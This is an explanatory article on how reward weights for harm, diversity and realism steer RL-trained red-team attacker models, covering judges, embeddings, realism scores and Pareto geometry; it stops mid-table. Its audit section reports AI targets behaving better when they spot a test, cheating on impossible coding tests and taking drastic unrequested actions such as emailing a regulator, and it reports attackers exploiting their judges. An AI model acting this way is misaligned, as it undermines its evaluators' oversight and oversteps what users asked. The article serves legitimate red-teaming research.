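# How Reward Weights in Trained Red-Team Attackers Shape Which Vulnerabilities Are Found

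## Trained attackers and their rewards

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it before hostile users do. For a language model, this means looking for inputs that make it misbehave, for example by insulting someone, explaining how to commit a crime, leaking private data, or obeying an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page. Writing these tests by hand is slow and expensive, and since 2022 researchers have also trained language models to write them. They use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model trained this way is the attacker, and the model it tests is the target model. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, scores whether the target's response is harmful.

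*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with roughly as much computing power as it spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. According to OpenAI's announcement of the system, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker was tested in a replica of a contest in which people had tried to hijack an AI agent. It found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 to resist the attacks the attacker had found. This kind of training may leave in place the weaknesses that such an attacker misses, and which ones it misses depends a good deal on its reward.

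### The training loop

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, uses a loop simple enough to follow from end to end. It starts from 96 harmful behaviours that the target ought to refuse. For each of them the attacker writes 16 different inputs, and the target answers every one. The judge reads each answer and returns a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, and this flag is the entire reward. The training program then compares the 16 inputs for one behaviour with each other, by giving each input $i$ an "advantage":

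$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the input's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Tava adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If 4 of the 16 inputs succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update raises the probability of the words in the successful inputs and lowers it for the words in the others. The updated attacker then writes the next batch.

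With this formula, if only one input in 16 succeeds, its advantage is close to 4, so a single lucky success pushes the attacker strongly toward that input. If none succeeds, every advantage is zero and the attacker gets no signal from that behaviour, even if some inputs nearly succeeded.

Larger systems add to this loop without changing its logic. GPT-Red can try drafts on the target and edit them before it submits a final attack. A validity check then assigns a reward of 0 to any attack that breaks the rules of the scenario, for example by altering a file that a real intruder could not reach. The targets train at the same time, so that the attacker faces targets that keep improving.

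In reinforcement learning terms, the attacker is a policy, a probability distribution over the inputs it can write. Training shifts probability from some inputs to others, and the attacker finds only the attacks it writes when sampled. A good attack can have such a low probability that it never appears in the samples.

Most designs also hold the policy back. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, write the usual objective as

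$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \,\right]$$

where $x$ is the attacker's input, $y$ the target's response and $r$ the judge's score. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the attacker's distribution $\pi$ has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model from which training began, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the text fluent and slows the attacker's drift towards a few favourite inputs. It also has a cost. *PISmith* (2026), a method for attacking AI agents, drops the penalty because it ties the attacker to a general-purpose model with no knowledge of effective attacks, and substitutes a plain bonus for randomness.

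### Successful prompts and vulnerability types

Researchers usually measure an attacker by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of its attempts that the judge counts as successful. Published figures may not be comparable, because the same term is used for different calculations. If an attacker makes eight attempts at each behaviour and succeeds once on each, its success rate over all attempts is 12.5%, but the share of behaviours with at least one success is 100%. Tava reports both figures separately. Wallace and colleagues, in one of their experiments, count a case as broken if any attempt succeeds, while OpenAI averages over all attempts in its announcement.

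Neither version shows how many different things are wrong with the target. A successful prompt is one input that worked once. A vulnerability type is a class of failures that share a kind of harm or a way of eliciting it. Wang and colleagues make the idea concrete with a grid: 14 categories of harm along one side, a list of attack styles such as role play or slang along the other, and each cell a type. Coverage is then the share of cells in which the attacker succeeds. An attacker with 900 successes in a single cell has a splendid ASR and almost no coverage. (Coverage depends on the list, of course. A type that nobody thought to put on the grid can't lower the figure.)

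A trained attacker can have a high attack success rate (ASR) without finding a broad range of vulnerabilities. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. He and colleagues took two existing methods for training attackers, *PISmith* and RL-Hammer, and used the attacks each one found to harden the same small model. *PISmith* had succeeded in 68.75% of its attempts during training, and RL-Hammer in 33.39%. Yet against the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks, the model hardened with *PISmith*'s attacks still failed 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the one hardened with RL-Hammer's. This is one comparison on one model, but He and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that *PISmith*'s extra successes were mostly rewordings of strategies it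 had already found, and that thousands of rewordings may teach a defender to block only one trick.

### From harm alone to harm plus novelty

Trained attackers showed this tendency to repeat themselves from the start. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, both as the attacker and as the basis for the chatbot it attacked. A smaller model judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Before any reinforcement learning, the attacker wrote half a million questions from a one-line prompt, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning on the judge's score raised that share to over 40%, but 78% of the trained attacker's questions contained the same word, because it had settled on versions of one hypothetical question.

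The team had tried to prevent this by including a KL penalty in the training loss, with weight $\alpha$ on the penalty and $1-\alpha$ on the harm-seeking part. The repetitive attacker came from the lowest setting, $\alpha = 0.3$. At 0.4, the attacker's questions were about as varied, and about as hard for the chatbot, as those written by paid human adversaries. So even in 2022, with harm as the only thing rewarded, this one weight strongly affected what sort of failures the attacker found.

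Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, traced the repetition to the objective. Once the attacker finds a few inputs that work, training reinforces those, and nothing rewards the attacker for trying equally good alternatives. They therefore added a small bonus for randomness and two novelty rewards, one for using different strings of words and one for differing in meaning. Both novelty rewards compare an input with everything the attacker has already written during training, so an input earns less reward as the attacker repeats it.

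The result was more varied attacks with no loss of success, and more success against some targets. An attacker with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier rated toxic from a Llama 2 chat model with a published toxicity rate of zero. This last result is somewhat doubtful because several of the replies that Hong and colleagues print are confused or condescending refusals. Few readers would call these toxic, but the classifier gave some of them scores above 80%.

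Later comparisons suggest that novelty rewards only partly prevent the loss of diversity. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the approaches against GPT-4 Turbo. An untrained attacker scored 0.24 on their diversity measure and succeeded 1% of the time. The harm-only attacker scored 0.02 and succeeded 96% of the time. With novelty rewards, the attacker scored 0.08 and succeeded 69% of the time, but results varied greatly between runs and the attacks still looked rather alike to human readers. Harm-only rewards still reduce diversity under newer training algorithms. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded only success in three runs, and the attackers kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original spread while their success continued to rise.

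### The weighted reward

Most of these designs fit one template:

$$R = w_h \cdot \text{harm} + w_d \cdot \text{diversity} + w_r \cdot \text{realism}$$

Each score is a number, often between 0 and 1, and each weight $w$ is a constant that the developer picks before training. The weights determine how much of one score can make up for a loss in another. With $w_h = 1$ and $w_d = 0.5$, an input that scores 0.1 lower on harm but 0.2 higher on diversity earns the same reward. The reward usually also includes the KL penalty, with a small weight of its own.

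The harm term trains the attacker to look for failures by rewarding whatever the judge scores highly. In many designs, the attacker gets a larger reward for a worse response, which builds in a preference for severity that an evaluator may not share.

Unlike harm, diversity is measured by comparing an input with others, either in the same batch or in the attacker's past output, so the same text can score high early in training and low later. Rewarding diversity is meant to stop the attacker from repeatedly earning reward for similar inputs.

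The realism term restricts the attacker to inputs that somebody might actually send. Perez and colleagues used a crude version that gave a fixed low reward to any output without a question mark. For targets that follow instructions, Hong and colleagues used a classifier to penalise gibberish. Their reward is probably the closest published match to the three-term formula, with a weight of 1 on harm, gibberish and both novelty rewards. Their attacker still sometimes succeeded with unfinished sentences, which one target tended to continue instead of answering. This is a real failure, but perhaps not the most important one for an evaluator to know about.

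Much of the variation between methods is in these reward terms. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark, rebuilds five well-known attackers on common code so that they differ only in their novelty reward and the constraint on the text.

### Why a type can go unfound

If one cell of the grid is empty after the attacker finishes training, the reward may be the cause. But an empty cell has four quite different possible causes, and it looks the same under all of them.

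The scores may not reflect some types of vulnerability. A judge trained on offensive language will not reward a leaked phone number, and Perez and colleagues warn that flawed classifiers can miss whole failure modes. Similarly, if the diversity score measures wording, a reworded old attack can score as high as a new kind of attack. Changing the weights can't fix these problems, because a larger weight doesn't add the missing information to a score. That requires a better judge or a different measure of diversity.

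The attacker may also miss a type of attack that registers on every score, because the combination rule always gives other attacks a higher total. If this happens only with the current weights, the developer can find the type by choosing different ones. If it happens with all possible weights, the developer needs a different rule. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes a related criticism of maximising harm. It argues that a tester has little reason to prefer a response that scores 0.96 for toxicity to one that scores 0.83, but the usual objective rewards the higher score and so steers the search away from milder failures that may matter just as much.

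Training can also miss a type that has a high total reward. The attacker may never write an input of that kind, or may settle on something else first. Wallace and colleagues saw some of GPT-Red's more intricate attacks, such as text that imitates the target's own reasoning, emerge only late in training, so a shorter run would presumably have missed them. When they trained against a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Longer or repeated runs, a better starting model, more varied targets or more exploration can help, but they don't always work. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that an added diversity reward improved some runs and made others collapse.

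Finally, the target may not have the weakness, in which case the attacker needs no repair. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed targets, attacks that broke one target often failed on others. The more thorough the search, the more strongly an empty cell suggests that the target lacks the weakness. Perez and colleagues treat a lack of failures as evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested.

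The claim that weighted sums systematically miss some kinds of vulnerability is only about how rewards are combined. An attacker's failure to find something supports that claim only after a further experiment has ruled out the other explanations. *AutoPI* (2026) contains a partial example of such an experiment. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% of the same scenarios when the attacker had to use one family of techniques. The weakness evidently existed and the success test could detect it, but the general attacker had not made full use of that family. The two percentages don't show whether its objective or its search was responsible.

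## How harm, diversity and realism are scored

Each weight multiplies a score that another program has already produced. What the attacker learns to look for therefore depends first on how those programs work and on which differences between attacks do not affect the scores.

### Harm

The simplest harm score is a probability from a classifier, which reads the target's response and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of several categories of harm. Beutel and colleagues used OpenAI's Moderation API and took the highest number in any category as the score. This works for any attack, but a high score shows only that the response was bad in some way the classifier covers. The attacker may not have produced the particular failure it was supposed to find.

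Beutel and colleagues therefore added a yes/no question for each goal. In one of their harmless test cases, the question was whether the text urges daily exercise. A language model answers, and the score is the probability it gives to "yes":

$$R_{\text{goal}}(y) = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{question}, y)$$

Here $y$ is the target's response. For attacks meant to draw out unsafe content, they averaged this score with the classifier's, with equal weight. The attackers mostly raised the classifier's score and neglected the goal question. Those trained to make several different attempts at each goal passed the classifier's threshold in 79% or 86% of attempts, depending on the version, but met the goal's own criterion in only 3%. This problem didn't appear in the prompt injection experiments, where the goal question was the only measure of success.

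A graded rubric measures how bad a response is as well as whether it is bad. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, have a judge grade each response from 0 to 1 on how well it matches the goal ($a$), how risky its compliance is ($\kappa$) and how much detail it gives ($\delta$). The harm score is

$$R_{\text{harm}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, a\,(\kappa + \delta)$$

Because $a$ multiplies everything else, harmful text on the wrong subject earns nothing. The rubric also rewards detail, so a response that complies fully in one short sentence has a $\delta$ near 0 and can't score much above 0.5. That makes sense for requests for instructions, but less for a leaked phone number or a slur, which does all its harm in a few words.

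A target may also refuse an input once and comply the next time, so some designs sample several responses. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) samples five and counts an input as a success only if the judge flags all five. If an input draws a harmful response with probability $q$, it passes this test with probability $q^5$, which is 59% for $q = 0.9$ but only 3% for $q = 0.5$. The rule selects reliable failures and discards most intermittent ones, although a model that responds harmfully to an input half the time has a serious problem.

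The opposite rule counts an input as a success if any of $N$ responses fails. This catches rare failures, but it also accumulates the judge's mistakes. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) examined the 20 prompts that were hardest to attack and found that almost all the successes recorded by one judge were false. The judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses to these prompts. At that rate, if the errors are independent, 100 samples have a 76% chance of containing at least one false success.

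### The judge as a hidden weight

Judges make more mistakes about some kinds of harm than about others. Suppose an attack in category $c$ really succeeds with probability $p$. The judge flags a real success with probability $t_c$, and wrongly flags a failure with probability $f_c$. The expected harm score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[h] = f_c + p\,(t_c - f_c)$$

so the effective weight on real success is $w_h (t_c - f_c)$. The developer chose one weight, $w_h$, but the attacker trains on a different one for each category.

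Suppose, for example, that $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$ for violent content, and $t = 0.4$ and $f = 0.1$ for dangerous financial advice. A violent attack that works 30% of the time has an average score of 0.305, while a financial attack that works 60% of the time has an average score of 0.28. The attacker scores higher with the violent attack, though it succeeds half as often. Doubling $w_h$ doubles both figures and does not change their order. A developer who had measured $t_c$ and $f_c$ could correct the scores separately for each category, unless $t_c = f_c$, in which case the score contains no information about success in that category.

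Real judges do seem to be uneven in this way. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges responses to two groups of requests. One covered violence, self-harm and crime, and the other covered automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. They translated every response into five languages and checked whether each judge's safety verdict stayed the same. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. For five of the judges, alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 on the violence group and from 0.09 to 0.58 on the advice group. Each of the five was less consistent on the advice group.

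The sixth judge, GPT-4o-mini, apparently gave every advice response the same verdict, so alpha was undefined. GPT-4o-mini had also written the responses, which may partly explain this. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the same responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. An attacker trained on Haiku's verdicts would find vulnerabilities almost everywhere in this category, while one trained on GPT-4o-mini's would presumably find none. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured consistency without correct answers to compare against, so their figures don't provide values for $t_c$ and $f_c$.

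Measuring a judge's accuracy requires human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with people's ratings of 6,642 responses to attacks. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the category of harm. The test was hard because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed the easy refusals. It is still relevant here because training pushes an attacker toward responses that a judge flags, so the sample contains the kind of cases that matter most for the attacker's reward.

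Some obvious remedies for judge error have limits. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so using a panel doesn't necessarily help. It also offers a benchmark restricted to the 41 behaviours, out of 100, that judges assess most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70%. This restriction is reasonable for comparing attacks, but a training reward based on it would give the other 59 behaviours zero weight. Rewording the judge's prompt can also change the reported rate of harmful responses even when the judge stays the same, according to research cited in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026).

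An attacker can also exploit the judge's errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, includes one from Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for attacks. The search found inputs that succeeded against the target, but also ways to exploit the model that scored the responses. The team replaced the numerical score with a judge that compares responses, which was harder to exploit.

### Diversity

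The oldest diversity score measures word overlap. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words two texts share, and self-BLEU applies it to an attacker's own output. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, score an input $p$ against a collection of other inputs $\mathcal{P}$ as

$$D_{\text{word}}(p) = 1 - \frac{1}{|N|\,|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{n \in N} \sum_{p' \in \mathcal{P}} \text{BLEU}_n(p, p')$$

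where $n$ is the length of the runs. Synonyms are enough to raise this score.

Embedding distance is meant to fix that. An embedding $\phi(p)$ is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. The diversity score compares an input with its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mathcal{N}_k(p)$:

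$$D_{\text{sent}}(p) = 1 - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{p' \in \mathcal{N}_k(p)} \cos\big(\phi(p), \phi(p')\big)$$

But an ordinary embedding mixes topic, phrasing and tactic, and the attacker can vary whichever is easiest. Ding and colleagues ran CALM, an earlier attacker rewarded for novelty in words and sentences, against GPT-4o. CALM wrote mostly about assassins, yet its word-level diversity score was 0.209, almost the same as the 0.219 of their own attacker, which covered many subjects.

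To solve this, they fed the input and response together into LLaMA-Guard-3-1B, a small safety classifier, and used its embedding. A model trained to sort harms into categories should represent what the harm is about and discard much of the rest. With this embedding in the same nearest-neighbour formula, CALM scored 0.011 and RedTopic 0.139. RedTopic is trained on this score, so a more independent check is how evenly its successes spread over a published list of harm categories. On that check, RedTopic improved on the other trained attackers by 21%, measured by entropy.

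Ding and colleagues validated the topic score on sets of prompts that shared either a template or a topic. The score should be high when the topics differ and low when only the templates differ. The values below are multiplied by 100.

| Set of prompts | LLaMA-Guard | DuoGuard | Qwen3Guard | Word overlap | Sentence embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics (1) | 15.24 | 14.70 | 26.31 | 3.71 | 20.88 |
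| One template, many topics (2) | 15.18 | 12.09 | 12.47 | 1.12 | 27.15 |
| One template, many topics (3) | 10.85 | 11.24 | 20.79 | 1.78 | 23.54 |
| Many templates, economic harm | 5.27 | 16.56 | 19.27 | 7.41 | 49.69 |
| Many templates, health advice | 2.64 | 13.90 | 17.41 | 2.67 | 25.71 |
| Many templates, malware | 3.12 | 9.85 | 13.70 | 8.63 | 48.61 |
| Many templates, many topics | 15.68 | 20.96 | 28.54 | 18.14 | 55.63 |

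The two conventional scores get this mostly backwards. Sentence embeddings rate prompts about malware in assorted templates as far more diverse than prompts about many different harms in one template. LLaMA-Guard separates the two groups, scoring every set with many topics at 10.85 or higher and every single-topic set at 5.27 or lower. DuoGuard, however, rates the economic-harm set as more diverse than any of the three sets with many topics, and Qwen3Guard's scores for the two groups overlap. The table therefore supports using LLaMA-Guard to measure topic, but gives much less support to the general idea that safety classifiers make good topic embeddings.

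LLaMA-Guard's success also means that its score nearly ignores templates. An attacker that uses one trick on fifty topics looks diverse. Beutel and colleagues had the reverse problem: they gave their attacker a different goal each time, and it pursued them all in much the same style. They therefore removed the goal from the embedding. They collect the embeddings of all the goals in a batch, find a basis $Q$ for the space that these span, and subtract the part of each attack's embedding that lies in that space:

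$$P = Q(Q^\top Q)^{-1}Q^\top, \qquad \phi_{\text{style}}(p) = \phi(p) - \phi(p)P$$

The remainder counts as style. The reward is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the new attack's style embedding and that of the most similar earlier attempt. With this reward, style diversity in the unsafe-content experiments rose from 0.38 to 0.48, while diversity measured on the full embedding barely changed (0.14 compared with 0.15). The average success rate fell from 86% to 79%, though runs varied a good deal.

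Song and colleagues measured how strongly the goal dominates an ordinary embedding. They took 50 harmful goals and drew attack strategies from two published lists, five from one and nine from the other. A language model wrote a prompt for each combination of goal and strategy. They then used two embedding models to compute the average cosine similarity between pairs of prompts.

| Strategy list | Embedding model | Same goal, same strategy | Same goal only | Same strategy only |
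|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

In the first row, changing the strategy and keeping the goal lowers the similarity by 0.07. Changing the goal and keeping the strategy lowers it by 0.37, more than five times as much. Across the four rows the ratio runs from 2.3 to 5.4. An attacker that can choose its own goals thus earns far more diversity reward from a new subject than from a new method. This is another hidden weight, like the one in the judge. (The prompts all came from one model, and if it tended to restate the goal in similar words, that would exaggerate the effect.)

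Removing the goal from the embedding can change which attacker looks most diverse. Song and colleagues did this with LEACE, which prevents any linear rule from predicting the goal from the embedding. On one benchmark, ADV-LLM's score fell from 0.305 to 0.004 after erasure, so nearly all its apparent variety came from the list of goals it had received. CoFiBreak moved from behind several methods to first place. It had some advantage because it had trained on a similarly erased embedding, but that doesn't explain the drop in ADV-LLM's score. Non-linear traces of the goal can also remain after erasure.

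Another approach drops distances and uses a fixed list. CoFiBreak's second diversity reward has a judge label each turn of an attack with any of seven strategies, and back up each label with a quotation from that turn. Let $p_{i,k}$ be the share of attack $i$'s labels that belong to strategy $k$, and $\bar{p}_k$ the average share in the group of attacks on the same goal. The reward is

$$R_i = -\sum_k p_{i,k} \log \bar{p}_k \;-\; \alpha\Big(-\sum_k p_{i,k} \log p_{i,k}\Big)$$

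The first sum is larger for attacks that use strategies the rest of the group rarely uses. An attack that uses only a strategy with a 50% share gets 0.69 from it, and one that uses only a strategy with a 5% share gets 3.0. The second part, with $\alpha = 0.3$, slightly favours attacks that concentrate on few strategies.

This kind of score is easy to interpret, and synonyms don't affect it much. But two quite different tricks with the same label count as one, and a strategy outside the list earns nothing. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they can't add new strategies to their list during training. For evaluation they used a separate dictionary of 397 finer strategies, and CoFiBreak found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful ones as the strongest rival. The seven labels evidently didn't limit it to seven tricks, although the embedding reward probably contributed to that result.

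Coverage also depends on the rule for filling a cell. Hu and colleagues use a grid of 14 safety policies and eight languages, and count a cell as covered only if the attacker finds more than 1,000 distinct successes in 10,000 attempts. An attacker with 900 distinct successes in a cell has found a weakness there, but the cell still counts as uncovered.

### Three meanings of realism

Papers use "realistic" for at least three properties. An input may be readable, it may be likely to come from a real user, or it may be plausible to the target, so that the target behaves as it would in ordinary use. An input can easily have one of these properties without the others. A message full of typos can be hard to read but typical of users. An instruction hidden in a web page can fool an agent although no user would ever type it. A real user's message can look like a test to the target if it asks for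 something harmful.

Readability is the easiest to score. The usual measure is perplexity, which reflects how badly a language model $\pi$ predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text with $N$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \pi(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely continuations at each step. Strings of random characters have very high perplexity. Gibberish detectors are classifiers that serve a similar purpose, and the one Ding and colleagues use returns a score from 0 to 1. Fluent text that nobody would send passes both measures. Both also penalise ciphers and deliberate misspelling, which are real attack techniques, so a readability term hinders an evaluator who wants to find them.

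To get closer to real users, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with chatbots. They then compare the perplexity of those real prompts, $\text{PPL}_{\mathcal{D}}$, with that of the attacks under each of $C$ safety policies:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\text{PPL}_{\mathcal{D}}}{\text{PPL}_c}$$

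If the real prompts have a perplexity of 30 and the attacks 60, the fidelity is 0.5. Attacks that are more predictable than real prompts score above 1, so bland attacks score well. The score also depends on whose prompts are in the reference set. Most chatbot users aren't attacking the chatbot, so a high score means a text resembles what a typical user writes, which may be quite unlike what a determined criminal writes. Hu and colleagues recommend prioritizing fidelity when estimating how often a product will misbehave in normal traffic, and suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for new risks.

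Other terms measure realism more roughly. Beutel and colleagues penalise length, partly because their attackers padded inputs with arbitrary text to look more diverse, and because real people are more likely to stumble on short, simple attacks. They also reward similarity to an example attack written in plain language. Ding and colleagues start each attack from a harmless text, by default a Reddit post, and reward the cosine similarity between that text and the target's response. This keeps the exchange on the subject of the post but doesn't measure whether anyone would have written the attack. When they removed the term, attacks succeeded more often but covered fewer topics, so it seems to work partly as a diversity reward.

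For agents, the third meaning of realism now matters most, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Most of the evidence comes from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays both the user and the computer systems around the target. The auditor is normally a prompted model, not a trained attacker, but anyone who trains an attacker against agents needs a similar realism score.

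One option is to have a judge rate the scenario's realism from 1 to 10. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) uses a rubric that gives 10 to a scenario with no obvious signs of a test and 4 to 6 to one with, for instance, generic company names. Unlike the fidelity ratio, this kind of rating can still be high for a rare situation if it is plausible. However, the ratings may hardly vary. In Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), *Audit tools of the trade*, most average ratings fell between 7.4 and 8.7, and agreement between judges was very weak (alpha of at most 0.15), which Slater and colleagues attribute to the narrow band of scores. The narrow band is also a problem for training, because the update subtracts the group's average reward, so a realism score that is about 8 for every attack cancels out, whatever its weight.

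Comparing transcripts in pairs gives a more sensitive measure. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) show a judge one audit transcript and one transcript from real use, and ask which is the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong transcript. For scenarios that tempt a coding agent to cheat on an impossible test, the rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor received real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

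In principle, an undetectable audit should win about half the time, but that depends on which transcripts are compared. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) therefore also scored real coding sessions, which won 43% of comparisons against other real sessions. Audits that continued a real session won 42%, and audits built from scratch won 29%. *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* (Menon) found that judges favour whichever transcript comes second. It also found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the judge, its win rates imply 28 to 45 percentage points more realism than its absolute scores. Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge behind the 32.8%, which casts doubt on the level of that figure, though less on the improvement.

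Harm itself lowers the realism score. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the harmful conversations as the tests, even though real users had written them. With such a judge, a realism term in a weighted reward partly cancels the harm term. The bias was weaker with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, so it depends on the judge as well as the conversations.

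Realism also changes which failures come up. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the target criticise the auditor's moves and choose the most lifelike. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5, with each target as its own judge. The audits became longer, more gradual and less blatant. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harm when it was buried in routine work, though it had refused when the harm was open. GPT-5.5's most worrying behaviour, drastic action that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, largely disappeared because the realistic audits never created the extreme situation that triggered it. The realistic audits also kept less closely to the behaviour they were supposed to test.

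Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes between signs of a test that come from careless simulation, which an auditor can remove, and signs that are part of the scenario, such as giving the model unusual authority. After Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, some targets took less unprompted action, apparently because they missed or ignored opportunities that now came later and among mundane details. Slater and colleagues found that using a real codebase cut the average cheating score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and target and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another, while Kissane and colleagues had found no significant change with their own real codebase. Such drops could mean that the target behaves well in realistic settings or that the auditor has stopped presenting the temptation. A realism score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and a reward that includes such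 a score will favour vulnerabilities that appear in ordinary-looking situations.

### What a weight cannot recover

Write $s_k(x)$ for the score of attack $x$ on measure $k$. If two attacks $x$ and $x'$ get the same score on every measure, then

$$\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x')$$

for every choice of weights. (The same is true if the developer multiplies the scores or applies thresholds to them.) The reward then gives the attacker no reason to look for $x'$ once it has found $x$, even if $x'$ exposes a different weakness.

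In most real cases, a new strategy does change the score, but only slightly. By Song and colleagues' figures, a new strategy moves an ordinary embedding by 0.07, while a new goal moves it by 0.37. A larger $w_d$ magnifies both by the same factor. To make a new strategy count for more than a new goal, the developer has to change the score itself, for example by erasing the goal from the embedding first.

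## Which attacks a weighted sum can select

A weighted sum can miss attacks worth finding even if the judge makes no mistakes and every important difference between attacks changes some score. An attack can lose under every choice of weights even though no single rival beats it on every score. The reason is geometric and can be shown with two scores. Ignoring diversity for now, we can plot each attack as a point, with its harm score $h$ on the horizontal axis and its realism score $r$ on the vertical axis.

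### The sliding line

One attack dominates another if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one. For example, an attack at (0.8, 0.7) dominates one at (0.3, 0.5), but attacks at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5) don't dominate each other, since each scores higher on one measure. An attack is Pareto-optimal if no other attack dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal attacks form the Pareto front. Hsiao, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis*, point out that every Pareto-optimal item is best under some way of combining the scores, though not necessarily under a weighted sum.

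With weight $w$ on harm and $1-w$ on realism, the reward is

$$R = w\,h + (1-w)\,r$$

The weights can be set to add up to 1 because only their ratio affects which attack wins. All points with the same reward lie on a straight line with slope $-w/(1-w)$. With equal weights, the line drops one unit of realism for each unit of harm, and with $w = 0.8$ it drops four. Lines for higher rewards are parallel to this one and lie further up and to the right. The winning attack is the last point the line touches as it slides in that direction without tilting. Changing the weights tilts the line. Emmerich and Deutz (2025) use the same picture to explain weighted sums in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, but they minimise the sum, so their line slides the other way.

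A rubber band stretched around all the points, together with everything inside it, forms their convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the points. A straight line sliding outward, whatever its tilt, last touches the hull at a corner or along an edge of the band, so its last contact is never at a point in a dent behind the band. A Pareto-optimal attack in such a dent is called an unsupported point.

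### Three attack families

Suppose that an attacker can choose among three families of attack, and that all attacks within a family get the same scores. Family A is very harmful but unrealistic, at (0.95, 0.10). Family B is realistic but does little harm, at (0.10, 0.95). Family C is in between, at (0.45, 0.45). A has lower realism than C and B has lower harm, so neither dominates it, and all three are Pareto-optimal. Their rewards are

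$$R_A = 0.10 + 0.85w, \qquad R_B = 0.95 - 0.85w, \qquad R_C = 0.45$$

As $w$ increases, A's reward rises and B's falls. Both equal 0.525 at $w = 0.5$, so the higher of the two is never below 0.525, and C never has the highest reward.

| Weight on harm | A | B | C | Winner | Winner with C at (0.60, 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.45 | B | B |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.45 | B | B |
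| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.45 | B | B |
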